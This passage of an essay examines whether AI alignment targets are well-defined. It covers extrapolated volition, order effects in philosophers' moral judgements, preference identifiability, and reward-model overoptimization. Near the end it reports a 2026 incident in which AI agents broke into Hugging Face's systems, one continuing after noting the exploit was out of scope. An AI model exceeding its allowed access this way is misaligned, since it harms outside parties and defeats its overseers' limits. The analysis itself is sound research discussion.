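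With several people, the result also depends on whether we combine their values before or after extrapolating. Say three people start at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, and all listen in this one-sided way. If we average first, we get 0.6, which climbs to 1, so A is best. If we extrapolate first, they end at 1, 0 and 0, which average one third, so C is best. A commenter on the online post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* favors combining people's wishes first, because agreement becomes harder to find the further we extrapolate. That may be good advice, but convenience doesn't make A the correct answer.

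### Order effects among philosophers

Real people may not reason like this woman, but there is evidence that order affects even professional philosophers' moral judgements. The evidence comes from experiments using the trolley problem. In the Switch case, as *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) describes it, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path.

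In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The order shifted all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also affected whether the philosophers afterwards accepted principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first.

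Some philosophers had hoped for a different result. Earlier experiments had mostly tested lay people, and according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, defenders of philosophical intuition replied that the findings might not apply to trained experts.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half rated Switch and Push, and the rest rated Switch and Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The researchers also told half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds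 before answering.

Across all participants, Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving it from slightly good to slightly bad. When Switch came first, 24 percent gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, and neither the instructions nor the delay reduced the effect. Professors who specialised in ethics showed a larger shift than other philosophers, from 26 to 56 percent across the Push and Drop versions, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

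The same people also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the question mentioned deaths, and 32 percent did when it mentioned lives saved. Familiarity with framing effects made no detectable difference. Answering the two versions differently would be reasonable if readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second question people saw, and answers there moved closer to an even split.

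The evidence about principles is weaker. In the 2015 experiment, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second, so the earlier result did not recur. But their views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop.

These results are only weak evidence about long reflection. In the slower group, people typically spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case, whereas Christiano's simulated person could take centuries. They also worked alone, and nobody told them afterwards how the order had affected the answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their result and still suspect that sufficiently expert people would resist order effects. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the classic papers on the trolley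 problem, to change her verdict with the order.

An early order effect can also fade. Suppose that after hearing X and Y, the woman learns a series of facts about the two lives, each of which moves her half the remaining distance to 0.7. The difference between the two orders starts at 0.25, halves with each fact, and is below 0.01 after five. The experiments are therefore evidence that training and a short pause don't make order irrelevant, but they don't show whether a much longer procedure would reach one answer or several.

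### A single viewpoint with all the facts

We might try to remove the effect of the order in which someone learns facts by giving her all of them at once and then asking what she wants. Several philosophers have denied that such a fully informed viewpoint exists.

David Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt's test, in which a person vividly confronts the relevant facts. Someone can learn the same fact from a statistic, a photograph or a story, and each may move her differently. Her reaction therefore depends partly on how somebody chooses to present the facts. For example, a diary might make the loneliness of plan C more vivid, while a film might make its parties more vivid.

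David Sobel (1994) asked how an adviser could know what whole lives are like. Written reports are not enough, because people can learn some things only by experience. But if she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. After years in a big city, for example, she cannot find out what life in an isolated religious community is like for someone who has known nothing else. Sobel considers erasing her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubts that this would give her one reliable standpoint from which to compare the lives.

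Connie Rosati (1995) argued that appreciating a life takes particular traits as well as information. A timid person may know every fact about mountaineering and still not see what a bold person sees in it. If some of these traits are incompatible, nobody could have them all, and a person altered enough to come close might no longer have the authority to speak for the original person.

These objections are much stronger against full information than against modest improvements. Fred doesn't need to live every possible life to learn which box holds the diamond. A developer could therefore limit E to the relevant facts. But which facts are relevant to choosing between quiet and adventure depends partly on what the woman cares about, which is what E is supposed to determine.

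In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that a fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this being recommending that the world be filled with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the actual Carlsmith can't understand, and saying that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He stipulates that he would agree if he went through the same changes. He asks whether the being has seen something precious or has simply turned into an alien, and doubts that there is an answer.

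In a more everyday case, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. Should an altruist's extrapolation include reading it? She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Someone who thinks the extrapolation procedure creates the values has no independent standard for deciding between the two views.

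Carlsmith also points out that information leaves much about a person's values undecided. If knowing a few facts about the world doesn't settle what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them doesn't either. For example, a fully informed woman would still have to decide how much quiet matters.

### Acting only where extrapolations agree

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this with the term "spread", which refers to the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish. For example, someone might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow for reasons nobody can foresee. Where the spread is large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* would have the AI do what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, for example, even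 if they disagree about much else.

This saves part of proxy error. Choosing D is still a determinate error, but the regret of choosing C still has no single value.

Whether the rule is useful depends on what happens when the system does nothing. Suppose the woman gets D by default. If the system acts only when every extrapolation agrees on the best plan, it will leave her with D, the one plan they all reject. Under a better version of the rule, the system would avoid any plan that every extrapolation ranks below some other plan. That excludes D but doesn't choose among A, B and C.

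Strict unanimity also becomes harder to reach as developers check more extrapolations. If one plan ranks above another in 90 percent of the possible extrapolations, it will rank higher in all of ten independently chosen extrapolations about 35 percent of the time, and in all of fifty about 0.5 percent of the time. A developer who wants any guidance will probably accept a lower threshold.

But a threshold that is too low can bring back circular preferences. Take four equally common extrapolations that rank four plans as follows:

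- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

Three quarters of them prefer A to B, three quarters prefer B to C, three quarters prefer C to D, and three quarters prefer D to A. A single ranking can agree with at most three of these four statements, so if we require more than 75 percent agreement, the circle cannot occur. For n plans, the same reasoning gives

agreement required > (n − 1)/n

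With a hundred plans, this is more than 99 percent. A lower threshold is enough when the extrapolations differ in a simpler way. The woman's extrapolations differ only in one weight, so majority preferences among her plans never form a circle, and a bare majority is enough. Developers would need to know something about how extrapolations differ before choosing a threshold.

Yudkowsky gave no exact figure for how much consensus was required, but he wanted it to vary with the action. Preventing a narrow range of futures would take less consensus than steering people into one. Within two days of drafting these rules, he demoted them to optional features of a pleasant future, because he had realised that if every change needs broad agreement, people may be unable to replace the programmers' original procedure, including its rule about agreement. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be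 able to rewrite the procedure completely. He also allowed that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and suggested that the AI could survey them to see whether one stood out.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), an online essay whose title abbreviates "coherent extrapolated volition", is more optimistic about agreement than most of the arguments above. It grants that people might diverge radically as they reflect, but claims that nearly all of them, including dictators, would choose a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways. The essay argues that rulers commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and an extrapolated ruler would no longer need to. Even a ruler who wanted to torture an enemy for ever would have no obvious reason to create trillions of copies of him.

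Commenters on the essay disagree. One argues that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a zealot who loses his belief in God might still think a just world needs a hell. The commenter adds that a selfish ruler might save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep only a small population to terrorise. Neither side has data on extrapolated people, and the essay's author describes the central claims as guesses.

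Even if the essay is right, the agreement it predicts is limited. Nearly every extrapolation would rank a flourishing world above an empty one, so a system that produced the empty one would make a determinate error. But the author would prefer an extrapolation of their own values to one of Putin's. The predicted agreement would not settle which flourishing world is best or how much people would lose by getting another.

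### Letting people choose the procedure

Developers could instead ask each person how she wants to be extrapolated. If the woman gives a complete answer, she fixes the order and the stopping point herself, and the regret of plan C is definite again. Running a procedure she didn't choose would then also be a clear mistake.

But she may be as torn about procedures as about plans. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method. Her answer could also depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast, and she might give another answer when asked which of those moods should count. Carlsmith also asks why her preferences about procedures should overrule all her others.

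How much she knows about the results also matters. If she knows that hearing X last leads to A and hearing Y last leads to C, choosing an order is just choosing between A and C, and the extrapolation hasn't helped her choose. If she doesn't know, she may commit herself to a result she would have refused had she known.

Using the procedure she would choose after extrapolation is a circular remedy, because we would need a procedure to find out which one she would choose. Many procedures would select themselves, as the program that decoded a potted plant's leaves could. As Carlsmith notes, someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could also make him grateful for it.

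There is also no obvious place to stop checking. Ten copies of a person could think about a question for a thousand years, but a hundred copies could check their work for longer. Carlsmith likens this to a game of naming the largest number. In practice, a developer can stop when further checking costs too much. The resulting target would be definite, but it would depend partly on the developer's budget.

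### Accepting several outputs

If no extrapolation procedure is privileged, we can keep all the reasonable outputs and report the regret against each, as with any set of admissible utility functions. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this approach. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake even if those selves disagree about nearly everything else.

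How many choices remain determinate errors depends on how many procedures count as reasonable. Suppose repeated coin tosses decide whether the woman hears X or Y next. Her weight never settles, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Accepting every output then means accepting every weight. A is best for the top three eighths of the range, B for the next eighth and C for the bottom half, so only choosing D remains a determinate error.

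C is best whenever the last argument was Y, so the 50 percent figure reflects only the coin toss, not the chance that C is right. If two thirds of the arguments in the developers' library were versions of X, C would be best a third of the time, and the developers could raise that share by adding more versions of Y.

### Values made by choosing

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot always discover their values by asking what some other version of themselves would want, and sometimes have to create them by choosing. Idealised selves can still be useful advisers. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere and explore other ways his life might go. He trusts it a good deal, but less if it founds a civilisation and becomes too strange for him to understand. He must then decide how far to defer to it, and he could refuse even if every procedure led to the same idealised self.

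On this view, proxy error depends on when we assess it. People can still make ordinary mistakes about means, because someone who already values a thing can fail to get it. But before the woman chooses between quiet and adventure, nothing determines whether C has a regret of 60 or 0. Once she chooses, one of those figures applies to later decisions.

A system can still treat her badly by choosing for her before she decides. Suppose it can keep A and C available until then, and waiting reduces the value she gets by 5 on either reading. She then gets 95 whether she settles on quiet or on adventure. If the system picks C at once, she gets 100 if she would have settled on adventure but only 40 if she would have settled on quiet. The case for waiting doesn't require there to be a fact about which she will choose, but it does assume that she will choose one of the two and that waiting loses little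 value.

The view also needs to say which choices count. If a recommender has spent months encouraging the woman to want adventure, her choice of C may not be her own. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out theory of what separates a choice that creates a value from an arbitrary pick, though he suggests that a value-creating choice does not leave the person indifferent. That test would not rule out the recommender's influence, because a woman it had persuaded would not be indifferent either.

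## Whether the gap can be measured

Researchers can't compare a proxy with V directly, so they must estimate its error from what people do, what they say when asked, and how other models score the same answers. When this evidence doesn't settle the size of the error, the reason may be that the evidence is too limited or that the error has no definite size.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose we watch a man choose among the four plans for years. He takes A whenever it is available, prefers B to C, and takes any of the others over D. We would naturally conclude that he values the plans at roughly 100, 70, 40 and 0.

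Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why a person's behaviour alone doesn't establish what he wants. They describe him as a pair made up of a reward function R, which is what he wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, with all his skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits his behaviour π whenever p(R) = π, and very different pairs fit the same behaviour.

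| Planner | Reward for A, B, C, D | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best available plan | 100, 70, 40, 0 | 60 |
| Picks the worst available plan | −100, −70, −40, 0 | 40 |
| Ignores the reward and follows fixed habits | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

All three pairs predict the same choices, so watching him for longer won't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function will fit that behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

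When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the man's behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair that fits must need at least about that many bits, because running the planner on the reward gives back the behaviour. The fixed-habits pair needs barely more, since it consists of the behaviour program, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero.

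Another short pair gives him a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the pair's length, but it makes him perverse, always picking the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of the man needs extra information, because it has to specify which parts of his behaviour are mistakes. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program could predict these prices without specifying what the goods are worth to these people. To specify that, we would have to add how much of each price is bias, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The silly accounts therefore seem simpler,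 and even if they weren't, we couldn't use simplicity to choose between the sensible account and its negative.

The claim that sensible accounts are longer is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with qualitative support and acknowledge that someone could design a programming language in which the sensible account is very short. The point about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

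One might also object that the argument proves too much, because a similar argument applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, but a strange "law" could ignore the initial conditions and just output the history. It could run the ordinary physics internally, so it would be hardly any longer than the usual explanation, yet nobody gives up on physics for this reason.

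The objection is fair about prediction, since an engineer could use either version of physics and build the same bridge. But an AI system that tried to help the man would give him A on the first account, D on the second and any plan on the third. The online post *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ascribes beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them. Accurate prediction isn't enough when we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences.

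Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply them. If we assume that people choose better plans more often than worse ones, we can reject the perverse planner. If we also assume that steady choices reflect some preference, we can reject the fixed habits. People already make assumptions like these about each other, and often agree.

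The man's values may still be determinate, since facts other than his behaviour might settle them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and believe that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call fits both. We could tell which one she has if we could read the procedure in her head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter Bob.

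Reading a brain in this way poses a problem of access, because it requires knowing which part of the brain represents the odds. Evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann cite about how people judge rationality raises a more serious doubt. For instance, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If well-informed judges would still make different normative assumptions, and nothing makes one set correct, then choosing the assumptions is part of choosing the target. The theorem is equally consistent with this possibility and with a definite V that behaviour does not reveal.

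### Means mistaken for ends

Even a perfectly rational person's choices can mislead an observer about what they value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

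The usual way of learning a reward function assumes that people compare two courses of events by the rewards they contain. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count what they expect to happen afterwards. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link up all the states, then unlimited data leads to

learned reward of a state = long-run value of the state + a constant

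The long-run value of a state includes everything the person expects to gain from then on, however unpleasant the state itself is. More comparisons of this kind bring the learned function closer to the wrong answer.

Even a slight confusion of this sort can be disastrous. In a version of their simplest example with numbers added, a day of holiday is worth 100 to someone and the day of travel before it is worth −1. After each holiday she works for an average of 98 days, worth 0 each, before she can travel again. She therefore gains 99 over a cycle of 100 days, or 0.99 a day. Suppose the proxy is right about everything except the day of travel, which it scores at 5 because travel leads to holidays. Repeating the cycle then has a proxy score of 1.05 a day, while travelling for ever scores 5. A system that maximises the proxy will therefore keep her travelling for ever, the worst available result,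 with a true value of −1 a day.

The regret is well-defined, at 1.99 a day. The standard method does not detect it, but other evidence could, such as her answer if someone asked whether she would travel if no holiday followed. Marklund and colleagues expect that future systems may separate means from ends, though perhaps not perfectly.

Their model assumes that every person has a clear division between what they value for itself and what they value as a means. Someone who took up running for her health, and has come to like thinking of herself as a runner, may be unable to say whether she would run if it did her no good. If nothing about her settles the question, her values are underdetermined.

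### Testing a procedure that nobody can run

If the target is what someone would want after centuries of reflection, nobody will ever observe it. A proxy's error is still defined if the extrapolation procedure is fully specified, but it cannot be observed directly. Researchers can run small parts of the procedure and check the proxy against the results.

Researchers can start by asking people a question, giving them time, information and arguments, and asking again. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers conflict with expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. A proxy trained on the original answers would have been wrong about these people's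 later ones, and a researcher could count how often.

We can't tell from the change of mind whether the argument improved people's judgement or merely swayed them. An experimenter could check by arguing for the opposite answer with a second group. If each group moves towards the answer it heard defended, this kind of deliberation has no single result for the proxy to match. If both groups move in the same direction, there is some reason to expect longer reflection to go that way too. But no finite test can show where the process ends. If 20 percent of people change their answers in the first round, 5 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, they seem to be settling down, but an argument that nobody has thought of yet could still move them.

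Researchers can also infer someone's values from her choices, the prices she would pay, and long interviews, then compare the results. If the methods disagree about which plan is uniquely best, at most one of their answers is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the methods may share a fault, as with the ten models that all missed a peanut allergy. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are likely to go wrong in different ways.

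Researchers can also test how well a system predicts what people will think later. Suppose it forecasts that 80 percent of its users will approve of its advice a year from now, and only 60 percent do. The forecast was 20 points too high, and nobody can adjust the target afterwards to make the system look better. But a system that can influence its users could easily pass this test by changing their opinions, since Bob approved of the conspiracy theories once he believed them. Researchers could instead have the system predict the later opinions of similar people who had never used it. Success would show that the system can forecast opinions a year ahead, which is useful but far short of predicting what people would think after centuries of reflection.

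### Disagreement between raters

Most measurements of proxy error don't attempt any extrapolation. They compare a model's choices with people's ratings, and people disagree.

Suppose that 100 people compare two answers and 70 prefer the first. A model that picks the first answer has predicted the majority perfectly, but it still contradicts a randomly chosen person 30 percent of the time. No model that sees only the two answers can do better. One that tried to imitate the group, by picking the first answer 70 percent of the time, would do worse:

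0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent agreement

Whether the 30 percent disagreement counts as error depends on the target. If the target is the majority's choice, the model makes no error. If one answer is better for everybody, either 30 people or 70 people chose the worse one, and the votes don't prove which. If each person is right about what suits them, any single answer will be wrong for at least 30 people.

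Developers often treat the minority's votes as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates how many labels in public preference datasets are noise. Its estimates range from very few to nearly half. If half the labels in a dataset were random errors, we could learn nothing from it about which answers were right. But two equally large groups who want different things could also produce an even split, with every label accurate. The paper acknowledges that noise is ambiguous when judgements are subjective.

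*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of annotators who favoured each answer, using four datasets with several ratings per comparison. A model trained this way can learn that a question is divisive, but the reason cannot be determined from the shares alone.

Researchers also use disagreement to estimate the highest accuracy that a model could reach. In *TASTE* (2026), designers compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs, with five raters for each pair. If v_a and v_b are the votes for the two designs, the ceiling for that pair is

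max(v_a, v_b) / 5

This averages 0.741 over the dataset. *TASTE* warns that any accuracy above 0.78 probably means that test data leaked into training or that the ground truth is wrong.

The figure is a ceiling on how often a model can match individual raters, but a model scored against the panel's majority could in principle reach 100 percent. *TASTE* describes the figure as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, but the formula includes the rater's own vote in the majority, which overstates agreement.

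To see by how much, suppose that all five raters toss coins. There are 32 equally likely results, of which 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one, and 20 split three to two. The formula then gives

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 ≈ 0.69

Raters with no shared taste would score 0.69, and the designers scored 0.741. Their score implies that two designers who rated the same pair agreed between 54 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses.

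*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this circularity by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, calculating the ceiling from one group's labels and scoring the model against the other's. If a model still seems to beat the ceiling, the researchers take this as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked data or mismatched procedures, not of superhuman performance. Their ceiling applies only to models that receive the same input and predict the same population of annotators. A model that also received each annotator's identity could do better, which is another reason not to treat the ceiling as a fact about values.

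### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity. If 95 percent of raters prefer one answer because it is longer, a model that learns to prefer longer answers will look very accurate, whether or not those answers serve anyone. Conversely, a 60 to 40 split may be a valid record of a divided population.

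Benchmarks for reward models raise the same problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports scores on seven benchmarks for its own reward models and many others. Three of these models are shown below. Each name ends with the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
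| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 |

Comparing scores across a row can mislead because some benchmarks are harder than others, so the order within each column is more informative. The 27-billion-parameter model is the best of the three on RewardBench, almost ten points ahead of the smallest. But it comes last on PPE Preference, and its average score is almost the same as the smallest model's.

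If the benchmarks all measured closeness to a single V over the same range of questions, we would expect their three rankings to match, apart from chance. So the benchmarks either have different targets or test different parts of one target, and we can't tell which from the scores. A developer who reports that a reward model is "94 percent accurate" should therefore name the benchmark.

These benchmarks also use fixed sets of answers. Optimisation moves a chatbot towards answers that score highly, which may be very different from the answers in the benchmarks.

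### Gold reward models

Measuring the effect of optimisation directly would require fresh human ratings at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they defined as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on 90 percent of the labels, optimised chatbots against those proxies, and measured the gold score throughout.

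One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that

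gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks when d is α/(2β), and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

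The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but researchers still use the method. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a gold model as a way to simulate imitating people, and treats people as one very large reward model that no trainable model can match exactly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves limits on how much gold reward any optimiser can obtain from a given number of comparisons and KL budget. In its results, the effect of noisy labels depends on the ratio between the noise and the variation in gold rewards, so the calculation needs a target whose values differ meaningfully.

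All these errors are well-defined because they measure the distance from one model to another, and the researchers can look up both terms. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling, OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, openly assumes access to the true objective. OpenAI adds that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, but sets that issue aside.

The stipulation also removes most of the difficulties with human values. A gold model gives each answer a single score, and in the 2022 experiments the answer with the higher score always counted as the better one. The resulting preferences could not be circular, incomplete or divided between groups. The curves therefore show what happens when a system optimises an imperfect proxy for a consistent target, but not what would happen if the target were inconsistent.

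The gold model is itself a proxy for the people whose ratings trained it, and it can also fail on unfamiliar answers. The gold model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories, and the paper warns that agreement with those votes doesn't show that the model's preferences are reliable for what a chatbot writes later. When a gold score falls late in training, the answers may have become worse for people, or they may have moved outside the range where the score is meaningful.

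### Standards fixed in advance

Großmann goes further and claims that alignment is not well-defined at all, partly because people's values conflict and partly because alignment is hard to test. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. If we decide which one counts only after something has gone wrong, we can describe almost any harm as unintended. We could then attribute every failure to misalignment, and no evidence could refute that explanation.

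Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done nothing wrong. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, anyone judging by consequences would have to call the system misaligned, and it isn't clear how long they would have to wait for a final verdict. He recommends the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known when it took place.

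The argument is convincing about tests, but it shows that an error needs a target that doesn't depend on the outcome, not that proxy error is undefined. Großmann accepts that alignment with a specified target is testable in principle. In one of his own examples, people could work out what the developers would have wanted without waiting for the harm. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a misalignment incident. One agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway.

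We can also legitimately use later evidence about an earlier aim. Fred said, before he opened the empty box, that he wanted the diamond, so we can call choosing box A a mistake without rewriting his intentions. Retrospective judgement becomes untestable only when nothing from before the event limits what we can count as the intention.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would have to meet an agreed ideal of a good assistant instead of maximising its user's preferences.

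Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, holds that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to identify the true moral principles. In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this into an account based on fair processes. According to OxTalks, a listing of talks at Oxford, they treat the principles that such processes produce as the proper target for alignment. They argue that rival targets, such as following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give incomplete guidance and do not justify the system's conduct to the people it affects.

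An agreed standard can make measurement straightforward. Suppose patients and staff at a hospital agree that its AI assistant must never reveal a patient's records without permission. Testers try 1,000 requests, and the assistant reveals records improperly in 12 of them, an error rate of 1.2 percent on those requests. The testers don't need to know how much each patient values privacy, and patients who value it for different reasons or to different degrees can accept the same rule.

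Tests of whether an assistant follows a rule give more definite results when the rule is precise. Testers have far more room to disagree about "be a good assistant" than about "don't reveal records". But testing an assistant against a precise rule won't show whether the rule is a good one, and a system can still break a rule that is fair. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that agreement on a procedure doesn't remove the other sources of misalignment, and it regards fair processes as governance tools that address only the question of whose objectives count.

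Agreed standards therefore answer Großmann's objection about testing, provided that people write them down first. They leave open his claim that human values don't determine a unique target, but people don't need to settle that claim to use the standards, because they can agree on a rule without agreeing on a utility function.

### Bounds that hold for any target

Some limits on proxy error hold whatever the target is. If values are underdetermined, these limits hold under every admissible utility function at once.

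Suppose two reward models disagree about which answer is better in 20 percent of pairs. In each of those pairs, one model is wrong, whichever answer is better. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20 percent, and at least one model has an error rate of 10 percent or more. This holds for any target that ranks one answer above the other in every pair. There is no matching upper limit, because both models may be wrong about the pairs on which they agree.

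We can also limit how much harm a proxy does by limiting how hard the system optimises it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers is unacceptable, and that a proxy selects the best of 16. The selected answer can be unacceptable only if at least one of the 16 is, and the chance of that is at most 16 in 10,000. This is true even if the proxy gives unacceptable answers the highest scores. People have to agree about which answers are unacceptable, but they don't have to rank the rest. With 60,000 samples, however, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is more than 99 percent, so the limit is useless.

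A similar limit covers averages. Take any target V that runs from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

change in average V ≤ √(KL/2)

For best-of-4 sampling, the KL divergence is about 0.64, so the average can't fall by more than about 0.56. At 2 nats, which is about best-of-19, the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules out any fall. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. A guarantee made without assumptions about the proxy or people's values therefore becomes uninformative long before developers would want to stop optimising.

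These limits apply to the difference between the optimised chatbot and the original. They don't limit regret, because the original may already be far from the best chatbot available. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier proof that sets a minimum for worst-case regret when the reward function is unknown. If any reward function is possible, every policy will have, under at least one of them, at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

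If two plans can each have any value from −1 to 1, choosing either one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better. A system can do better than a coin toss only if its developers assume something about what people want.
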